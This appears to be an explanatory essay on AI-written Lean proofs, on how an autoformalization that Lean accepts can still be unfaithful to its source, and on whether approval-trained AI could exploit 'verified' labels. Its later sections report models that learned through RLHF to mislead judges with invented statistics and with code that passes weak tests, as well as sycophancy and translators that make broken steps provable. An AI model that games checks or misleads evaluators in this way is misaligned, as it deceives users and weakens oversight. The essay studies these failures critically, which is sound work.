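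Bloom answered about three hours after Nguyễn's first message. The proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked, but he had asked two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's solution seemed to have no bearing on it. The easier one appeared in two fairly obscure collections of problems in 1997, and its solution was short, at the level of a mathematical competition. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and misstated it. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

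Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, described the Lean statement as a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". This was compatible with what Bloom and Tao said, because the statement was slightly stronger than the website's version but weaker than the problem in the 1996 paper. "Erdős problem 124" could refer to more than one text, and a formalization can only be faithful to a particular text.

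The problem's age also made the public description more impressive. Bloom pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried to solve it. He hadn't tried this one himself before adding it to his site. For most readers, the news was that the theorem had been hard to prove and that mathematicians cared about it, but a proof checker can't establish either of those things.

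This is a mild case because the theorem was true, the proof was valid and the correction came the same day. The correction was quick partly because the argument was short enough for people to read, and partly because the maintainer of the problem list was paying attention. Longer proofs in more technical fields are harder to correct this way.

### A certificate for a different proof

By August 2026 OpenAI was releasing Lean proofs in batches. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then "formalized each argument in a Lean certificate".

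The company gave readers more help than usual. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file in the release lists twelve main results, the Lean statement for each and the axioms used, so readers who want to check the translation can start with twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review had yet to begin. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats the connection between the manuscripts and the Lean code as essential to assessing the release, though its approach doesn't require reconstructing every line of the proofs.

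The claim that a model has formalized an argument is stronger than the claim that it has proved the same theorem in Lean. The difference became important in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This million-dollar prize problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI claimed that they don't, because a solution can "blow up" in a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company said that its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalization and verification.

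The Lean files came with a note saying that they contained formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differed. One lemma in the paper concerns a function F and a second function, N⁻¹F, obtained from it. It limits the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives by using F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5:

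paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs to control one more derivative of F. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, but the terms shrink roughly as the third power of frequency in the paper and as the fourth in Lean. Either rate makes the sum finite, but the faster one requires the extra derivative.

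In another, larger mismatch, the paper bounds an effect of pressure using a single quantity, while the Lean proof uses a substantially different argument and reaches a bound that also depends on a second quantity. Bastounis and colleagues could not recover the paper's bound from the Lean version.

They also asked OpenAI's own chatbot to look for discrepancies in the lemma about derivatives, and it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. This suggests that checking for such mismatches need not take long, although they had told the chatbot which lemma worried them, and it might not have found the problem without that hint.

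Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and their point is that it gives no such assurance for the paper's own lemmas and reasoning. A much simpler example of theirs makes this easier to see. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

and suppose that someone wants to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the chatbot a proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, as setting x = 0 shows, since p(0) is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a correct Lean proof. Anyone told that the original argument "passes in Lean" would have been misled, even though the theorem is true. LeanSide silently corrected students' proofs in much the same way.

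Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians have been trying to read is not the one a computer has checked. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper bound in other work can't rely on the Lean code for it.

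The same article overstates what Lean guarantees. It calls a Lean formalization a "certificate of logical watertightness" and says that code that runs without errors verifies that a proof "contains no inconsistencies". But Lean accepted the bridge argument with contradictory premises, and the article later describes a case in which the code and the written proof differed.

### What a more careful claim looks like

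*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes another large proof for which AI agents wrote all the Lean code. It proves a published theorem in quantum computing theory. The project's build contains no unfinished proofs and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate comparator repository confirms that the theorem matches a statement declared in advance.

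The people running the project then compared that statement with the original paper themselves. One of the paper's authors helped them trace every definition down to Lean's basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. Even a theorem that looks correct means something else if one of its terms is badly defined. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a research project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

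This still doesn't certify the wording of the original proof. The audit also depends on how carefully people did it, and some of them had an interest in the project's success. But a reader knows which statement the machine checked and who compared it with the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. They reportedly include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function.

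OpenAI's own description was fairly cautious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI also promised to keep earlier versions public when it made corrections.

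Others were less careful. A Hindustan Times headline, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, continued with the claim that it "just cracked hundreds more". The article quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who had produced the zeta function result would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The overstatement came more from the reception than from OpenAI's technical caveats. But the company also said that it hoped to push the frontier of human knowledge, which does little to encourage people to read the manuscripts as unfinished data.

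OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims or hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problem, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI's account is right, it was still auditing the manuscripts after publishing them.

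Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that errors are rare, because nobody could have checked hundreds of research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors that might be serious. He was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean formalization, which were more than half. Fakti reports that, according to a company representative, about 50% of the results were released without full verification. The two figures may count different things, but with either one, a reader can't assume that Lean has checked a randomly chosen manuscript.

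The proportion may also vary between fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, possibly because Lean's mathematical library lacks many of the definitions that number theorists need. In the discussion of Erdős 124, Buzzard had noted that mathematicians couldn't yet use the library to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. A model could write the missing definitions, but someone would have to check that they were right.

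When only some results in a large release are verified, a reader who hears that the collection "includes Lean proofs" may give the rest the same credit, even though each Lean proof may be valid. VIPER didn't have this problem. Some users of the password manager made a similar mistake when they took an icon on certain features to cover the whole program. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have made it harder for readers to confuse them with the rest.

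Expert advice can create similar confusion. OpenAI mentioned in its announcement that it had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed the findings.

Some mathematicians couldn't judge the papers even by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a commentator describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae reports more mixed views. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another thought the papers he had seen were better at citing earlier work. An unreadable paper may still contain a correct proof, but readers who can't follow the argument have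 to rely on the Lean check, if there is one, and on someone having read the formal statement.

On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, exists in the precise sense that mathematicians require. Outsiders could not check the claim at all, because OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee said that before releasing the proof its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

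## How can an unsound conclusion pass a formal check?

Everyday arguments, unlike most mathematical ones, leave many assumptions unstated, so anyone who turns one into a formal proof has to decide how to fill the gaps. Language models can now do this translation, which researchers call *autoformalization*. A translation is *faithful* if it states what the original text meant. A proof checker can't test faithfulness, because it receives only the translation.

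Suppose someone argues, "The drug lowered blood pressure in the trial, so hospitals should adopt it." A faithful translation into Lean has a single premise:

```lean
theorem adopt_drug (Drug : Type) (LoweredBP Adopt : Drug → Prop) (d : Drug)
    (h1 : LoweredBP d) : Adopt d
```

This statement has no proof, because nothing in it connects `LoweredBP` with `Adopt`. A translation system can make it provable by adding a premise, "Hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure":

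```lean
theorem adopt_drug_2 (Drug : Type) (LoweredBP Adopt : Drug → Prop) (d : Drug)
    (h1 : LoweredBP d) (h2 : ∀ x, LoweredBP x → Adopt x) : Adopt d :=
  h2 d h1
```

Lean accepts the second version. People who oppose adopting the drug probably don't dispute the trial result, but they doubt that lower blood pressure is enough reason to adopt it, since the drug might also damage the kidneys or cost ten times as much as the current treatment. The whole dispute is now about `h2`, which the speaker never stated and Lean accepts without proof.

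### A premise that nobody stated

Adding a premise can be reasonable, because the speaker must have had some link in mind between the trial and the recommendation, and a formal version has to include one. Many premises could provide that link. A much more plausible one than the sweeping version is "Hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure, has tolerable side effects and costs no more than existing drugs." With that premise, though, the proof would also need facts about side effects and cost, which the speaker didn't supply. The sweeping version is the hardest to believe, but it makes the proof easiest because it requires no further facts.

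No choice of premise avoids the dispute. If everyone accepts the trial result, the added premise must be at least as uncertain as the conclusion, because a valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together. A reader who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3 can't consistently give more than 0.3 to any premise that completes the argument. The reader may later find the premise convincing and raise both probabilities, but the proof checker's result is not a reason to do so.

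A reader can recognise an added premise by checking whether a sentence in the original asserts each formal premise. This is easy in the drug example and harder when the addition sounds like common sense. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) describes a system that added the premise that x is human while repairing a gap in an everyday inference. A language model that compared the translation with its source did not flag the addition.

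The same thing happens with legal texts. *Know Your Limits* compares several ways of deciding what follows from real contracts. Language models often relied on assumptions that weren't in the text. One method translated the text into formulas and passed them to a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can be true together. This method enforced strict validity and gave more cautious answers. But the most accurate method had the language model do the formal reasoning itself. Strictness has a drawback when the text leaves things out, so a developer who wants more definite answers has a reason to let a system supply the missing assumptions.

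### A faithful translation of a false source

An accurate translation can still carry over an error from the source. The trial report may state that the drug lowered blood pressure when in fact the treatment group's monitors were reading ten points too low. The translator copies the claim into `h1`, and the checker accepts the proof. Comparing the two texts won't reveal the error, because they match.

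Better translation can't fix this, because a faithful translator has to keep the false premise to report the source accurately. The only way to find the mistake is to check what supports the source's claim, which here means looking at how the researchers measured blood pressure. A reader should be especially careful when a system describes a premise as "taken from the report", since a premise can be in the report and still be false.

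### Changed and missing words

The theorem `adopt_drug_2` also has a fault that is easier to overlook. It uses `LoweredBP` both for lowering blood pressure in the trial, which the speaker reported, and for lowering it in hospital patients, which the added premise is presumably about. With separate symbols, the proof would need another premise, that what worked in the trial will work in hospitals. A doctor whose patients are much older than the trial's volunteers might reject that premise. To catch this fault, a reader has to check whether each symbol can mean the same thing everywhere it appears.

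The order of phrases in a formal statement also matters. "Every patient has a dose that lowers their blood pressure" is a much weaker claim than "One dose lowers every patient's blood pressure", but in symbols they differ only in whether "for every patient" or "there is a dose" comes first. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, list this swap among four common errors that Lean's type checking doesn't catch. The others are a missing premise, a conclusion that is too general and a silent change in the type of a quantity. In their pilot study of 400 machine translations, these four errors made up 94% of the changes of meaning that people labelled.

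Changing a variable's type, which can take a single character, can make a false conclusion provable. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave translation systems steps of mathematical reasoning that contained deliberate errors. One step assumes that x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5 and wrongly concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A system called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise became impossible, and an impossible premise implies every conclusion, including this false one.

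In another case the false step was

1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

The model Qwen Plus declared n to be a natural number. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides became 0 and the equation held.

A formal checker is more likely to expose a missing premise than a missing exception. Suppose a hospital's rule is to adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure unless it damages the kidneys. Proving that the hospital should adopt a particular drug then requires a premise that the drug is safe for the kidneys. If the translator drops the exception, the rule covers more drugs and the proof succeeds without that premise. Dropping one of the argument's own premises usually makes the proof fail, because the remaining premises are not enough to prove the conclusion. In one example from Cornish and colleagues, the system Herald left out the condition that three numbers were roots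 of a particular equation. The theorem became false, and the prover refuted it with the numbers 1, −1 and −1.

Some omissions make no difference to the check. The trial report might also record that a tenth of the patients fainted. A person weighing the evidence would want to know this, but Lean would accept `adopt_drug_2` with or without it, because in Lean's logic an extra premise can't cancel a conclusion that already follows. Lean would accept the theorem even with a further premise that hospitals should never adopt a drug that makes patients faint, although the premises would then contradict each other.

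To find omissions, readers have to start from the original text and check that each qualifier, such as "unless", "except" or "in patients under 60", has a counterpart in the formal version. Searching the formal version for unfamiliar premises won't reveal what is missing.

### The conclusion among the conditions

Most readers would notice if a translator listed "hospitals should adopt the drug" as a premise, but they might miss it inside a definition. A translator could define a successful drug as one that lowered blood pressure in the trial and that hospitals should adopt, and translate the speaker's premise as `Successful d`. In English, the theorem would read "The drug was successful, so hospitals should adopt it", which sounds like an argument. Readers would have to look up the definition of `Successful` to see that the theorem assumes its conclusion.

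In a more obvious case, Cornish and colleagues altered a step in a shopping problem so that it said the change equals the amount paid plus the total cost, instead of minus. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the wrong equation as both a hypothesis and the conclusion, so the proof only had to cite the hypothesis. There may be an innocent explanation, since the step looks like a definition of "change" and translators normally enter definitions as assumptions. But any equation entered in both places would have passed.

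### How often do translation systems do this?

Cornish and colleagues require a faithful translation to be true if the original step is valid and false if it is invalid. They call a translation "true" when its formal conclusion follows from its formal premises. A translation into well-formed Lean can still be unfaithful in three ways, shown here with the drug argument.

| Failure | Original step | Formal statement | Example |
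|---|---|---|---|
| Error induction | Valid | False | The speaker states the general rule about drugs, but the translation leaves it out |
| Silent correction | Invalid | True | The speaker states only the trial result, and the translation adds the rule |
| Semantic drift | Valid or invalid | Has the right truth value but a different meaning | The speaker states both premises, and "should adopt" becomes "may adopt" throughout |

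Detecting error induction and silent correction doesn't require a correct translation for comparison. The researchers took 1,179 chains of mathematical reasoning that human experts had marked as free of errors, and divided them into 12,784 checkable steps. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. GPT-5.2 then wrote a plausible but wrong version of each step. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. Proving the translation of a wrong step shows silent correction, and disproving the translation of an original step shows error induction.

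The method depends on the altered steps being incorrect. Three language models classified an average of 97.8% of them as incorrect, and human annotators who examined a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's classifications 95.9% of the time. Excluding the steps classified as still correct changed no system's overall score by more than 0.01.

All four systems built specially for translation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps into true statements, but on the three harder problem sets it was also the most likely to turn a broken step into a provable statement. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean, which rewards a provable statement whether or not it matches the text.

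The four general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, silently corrected fewer errors. This may be partly because they are much larger and partly because their instructions prohibited corrections and included two examples of false statements translated exactly as written. The same models may silently correct more errors when a user only asks for a Lean proof.

The name "silent correction" is a little misleading, because often nothing is corrected. When the researchers changed 2 × 54 = 108 to 2 × 54 = 118, the system StepFun restored the right answer. But when they changed a length from 13 units to 12, GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and wrote the theorem 12 = 12. Given the false claim that 1000 − 2 = 686, Kimina kept the claim and added contradictory premises to prove it. This last case is the most dangerous for a reader who looks only at the conclusion, because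 the false statement appears there unchanged, with a proof that Lean accepts.

The benchmark's overall score can hide such cases. It combines the rate of error induction among original steps (E), the rate of silent correction among broken ones (S) and the share of all inputs for which a system produces no well-formed Lean (F):

unfaithfulness ≥ ½E + ½S + F.

A hypothetical system with E = 0.05, S = 0.30 and F = 0.05 scores 0.225, while another with E = 0.10, S = 0.10 and F = 0.20 scores 0.30. The first looks more faithful because of its lower score, but it passes three times as many broken steps. Goedel similarly had the best overall score of the four specialised systems despite its silent corrections, because it seldom failed to produce usable Lean. For someone deciding whether to trust a "verified" label, an undeserved pass is much more harmful than no output.

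The score is a lower bound because the method can't detect semantic drift. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1. Their rates also don't carry over to arguments like the one about the drug. An everyday argument with a missing premise is incomplete rather than false, unlike a broken step in mathematics, so a translator that never added anything would reject most of what people say to each other.

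High rates of silent correction also don't show that models set out to cheat. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises in Lean themselves. Between 87% and 99% of the results compiled, and the paper found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. When the two tasks were separate, GPT-5 made up axioms while trying to finish proofs, which could be detected by comparing its two outputs. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, and a language model asked to judge the translations didn't detect the errors.

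### Can a second check catch an unfaithful translation?

Checking a proof's axioms is easy to automate but doesn't address most of these failures. *ProofGate* reports an audit of 635 proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry` or relied on any axiom beyond Lean's usual ones and those needed to trust its compiler. But an automatic comparison of meaning flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on one standard test as misaligned. That comparison is fallible, though its result was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found in related work. The axiom audit would also miss an added premise like `h2`, because it is a hypothesis rather than an axiom.

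The alternative is to compare the translation with the source. Xu and colleagues' system uses a language model to check separately whether every symbol stands for something in the source, whether every formal statement means the same as its source sentence, whether every claim in the source appears in the translation, and whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps. The prover checks the form of the Lean code. If any check fails, the system revises the translation, up to five times.

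Some wrong translations passed every check. The table shows the results for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, and e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Problems | Passed every check | Passed but wrong | Wrong, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 81.0% | 9.0% | About 1 in 9 |
| e-SNLI | 50.3% | 10.7% | About 1 in 5 |

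The true figure for ProofNet is probably higher, because the language model that checked the translations approved 72.1% of the ProofNet translations that human annotators considered wrong. Comparing individual statements still helped, since without it the share of e-SNLI problems that passed but were wrong rose from 10.7% to 28.0%.

The check for omissions did worse on e-SNLI. It rejected 47.5% of the translations that annotators considered complete and missed all those they considered incomplete, although the published rates imply that very few were incomplete. None of the four questions directly tests whether each premise came from the source. An added premise may have no source sentence to compare it with, which is how "x is human" could pass. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a check that traces each premise to the source.

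They also prove a limit on what any extra check can achieve. Suppose that w is the share of problems for which a system returns a wrong translation that has passed, and c is the share for which it returns a correct one. An extra check misses a fraction m of those wrong translations and rejects a fraction f of the correct ones. If the system produces the same sequence of attempts as before, the new share of wrong passes, w′, satisfies

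m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f.

If 10% of results are wrong passes and the new check misses 40% of them, at least 4% of results will still be wrong passes. The upper limit can be above 10%, because when the check rejects a correct translation, the system tries again, and the new attempt may be wrong and pass.

Revision causes errors in practice too. In the revisions that the system kept, every new error in the meaning of a statement came from an attempt to fix something else. About half came from fixing types, and the rest from fixing the reasoning or the syntax. Xu and colleagues traced five cases on the mathematical problems in which a revision made a faithful translation unfaithful. The system kept three of these revisions because they improved the prover's result, in two cases despite warnings about their meaning. The researchers had ranked progress with the prover above such warnings, and they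 suggest that a rule that weighs both would help. The same ranking would favor a translator that adds a sweeping rule about drugs to get a proof through.

Human translators make these mistakes too. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 of ProofNet's own formalizations, which researchers use as correct answers. The audit found that 204 (56%) were unfaithful, including 104 that were mathematically false. The other 100 are harder to notice because a failed proof won't reveal them.

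### What does a fully validated answer predict?

A system can also check an answer one step at a time and report how many steps passed. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles that give premises in English and ask whether a further statement is true, false or uncertain. Five language models wrote out their reasoning in steps. The system translated each step separately and gave it to an automatic prover. It labelled an answer fully validated if every step passed and partially validated if only some did. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that were correct.

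| Puzzles | Fully validated | Partially validated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, written by experts | 87.4 | 78.5 | 8.9 |
| ProofWriter, generated by a program | 91.3 | 65.5 | 25.8 |
| ProverQA, with six to nine steps of reasoning | 65.3 | 57.1 | 8.2 |

Full validation is a useful sign that an answer is correct, especially on ProofWriter, and it can be checked without knowing the right answer. But on ProverQA more than a third of the fully validated answers were wrong, mainly because the models stopped too soon. When a ProverQA puzzle had a definite answer, they replied "uncertain" 47.4% of the time, usually after a series of valid steps about half as long as a successful one. Every step of such an answer can pass even though the steps stop before settling the question.

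Canoğlu and Qara therefore ran the prover again whenever a model's answer was "uncertain", using the original premises and the validated steps. The prover settled 378 of these cases and got 326 right. In the other 52, about one in seven, it formally proved a wrong answer. In 41 of those, the translation had made the premises contradictory, for instance by misreading an "either … or" that meant "not both".

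The procedure first tried to prove the statement, and tried to prove its negation only if the first attempt failed. Contradictory premises therefore tended to produce the answer "true". After this stage, the share of false statements that the system labelled true rose from 2.7% to 6.0%. Trying both proofs every time would expose a contradiction whenever the prover found both. Lean users can do the same by hand. With the drug argument, they would also try to prove from the same premises that hospitals should *not* adopt the drug.

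`adopt_drug_2` would pass that test because its two premises are consistent, and it would count as fully validated because its only step is valid. In the puzzles, the premises were given, so an answer that followed from them was correct by definition. But a reader can reject the premise in `adopt_drug_2` that hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure.

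## Could persuasive AI systems exploit the word "verified"?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on readers' ratings, and a reader asks it about the blood pressure drug. The chatbot could explain in plain words why the trial result might not justify adopting the drug, or it could show a Lean proof that hospitals should adopt it, with the sweeping premise among the hypotheses, and call the conclusion "verified". If readers rate the second answer higher, training will make answers like it more common, even if nobody at the company wants that.

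This prediction holds only if training rewards approval rather than correctness, formal presentation raises approval, and readers don't examine the premises. Even then, formal presentation would have to compete with everything else that raises ratings, such as length, confidence and agreement with the reader.

Developers who use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) meet the condition about approval, at least in part. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers now train for many other goals, but it treats *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a prominent failure of the method. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius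 Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

### What training on approval did to judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes people's ability to judge a model's answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Experienced judges assessed work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

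The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from judges who had no time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| | Passages, untimed judges | Passages, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
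| Wrong work that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved more of the work in all three cases, although its correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in questions can't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

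The trained passage model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its fallacies were harder to spot. In one case it wrongly claimed that a change in journal funding would bring publishers more money, and supported the claim with what looked like quotations containing figures on research spending and national income. Wen and colleagues report that the model had invented statistical evidence. The judge agreed with the model, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

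The programs are more relevant to the word "verified". Judges in a pilot study had mostly tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test a judge wrote. They were also more tangled and had fewer of the small, named functions that make a program easy to read. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests instead. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The model's attempt before training passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

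A passed test and an accepted Lean proof are both accurate results, but each covers less than the judge wants to know. The experiment therefore shows that training can make work pass a limited check without making it correct, and that people will accept the work partly because it passed. But these judges chose and ran the tests themselves. Someone who sees only a "verified" label might trust it less than their own test, or might not think about what it covers at all.

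The models were tiny by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and judges with more time might have caught more errors. A brief search found no later versions of the experiment with larger models, though it could easily have missed some.

### Persuading people with many facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models and reported their opinions before and after. The researchers used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot could then draft at least 12 replies and send the one the reward model scored highest.

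In two open-source models, selecting replies for belief change increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points. It also added about one checkable factual claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The researchers also compared eight prompts, and the most persuasive was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one to simply be as persuasive as possible. Under other prompts, one version of GPT-4o made fewer than ten checkable claims per conversation, and 78% were accurate. With the facts prompt, it made more than 25, but only 62% were accurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

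*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In text conversations about British policy, they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI increased real donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

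The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

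People were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). This supports the condition that readers leave premises unexamined, at least in a conversation with dozens of claims in about 15 minutes. Readers of a formal argument with two premises would have more time to examine each one.

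Neither study isolates the effect of formal style or a "verified" label. All the AI persuaders in the 2026 opinion experiments had the same instruction to provide information. The researchers did examine emphatic and hedging words, but these didn't explain the AI's advantage, and the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did. The strategies discussed in the main results of the 2025 study include storytelling and appeals to a listener's moral values, but not formal notation. A message full of statistics may look rigorous, but these experiments can't separate the effect of that impression from the effect of having more reasons to agree.

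The results may even count against the hypothesis. The Lean proof about the drug has only two premises, whereas a persuasive chatbot could mention 30 facts about blood pressure in the same conversation. If people are persuaded by the number of facts, training for persuasion might favor listing many facts over giving proofs.

The AI's effect on opinions also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again a median of ten months later. A developer who collects ratings right after a conversation would reward the initial effect without learning that most of it fades.

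### Quotations marked as verified

One experiment showed its judges a "verified" label. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they couldn't see. In a *debate*, two language models that had the story argued for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, one model with the story argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. Whenever a model quoted the story, a program checked whether those exact words appeared there and marked the quotation as verified or unverified.

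Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, which was sensible because they had no other direct evidence about the story. With AI judges, accuracy fell when the models arguing for the answers could not quote the story, because a model defending a wrong answer could then lie more easily.

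A verified quotation can still support a wrong answer. Suppose a judge has to decide why a pilot in a story turned her ship around. A model answers that she was afraid and quotes the sentence "Her hands shook as she turned the ship", which a program confirms is in the story. The story's next paragraph says that two of the three engines had failed and that the cabin was freezing. The quotation is genuine, but the judge never sees the lines that explain it. A model could also quote a character who is lying, or a suspicion that the story later proves wrong.

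A long story usually has something that seems to support either answer. Suppose a model can find a plausible quotation for the right answer in 95 stories out of 100, and for the wrong answer in 80. If a judge initially thinks both answers are equally likely, the fact that a model found a quotation for one should raise the judge's confidence in that answer only to 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%. The content of the quotation might justify more confidence, but the judge has to remember that the model picked it from thousands of words.

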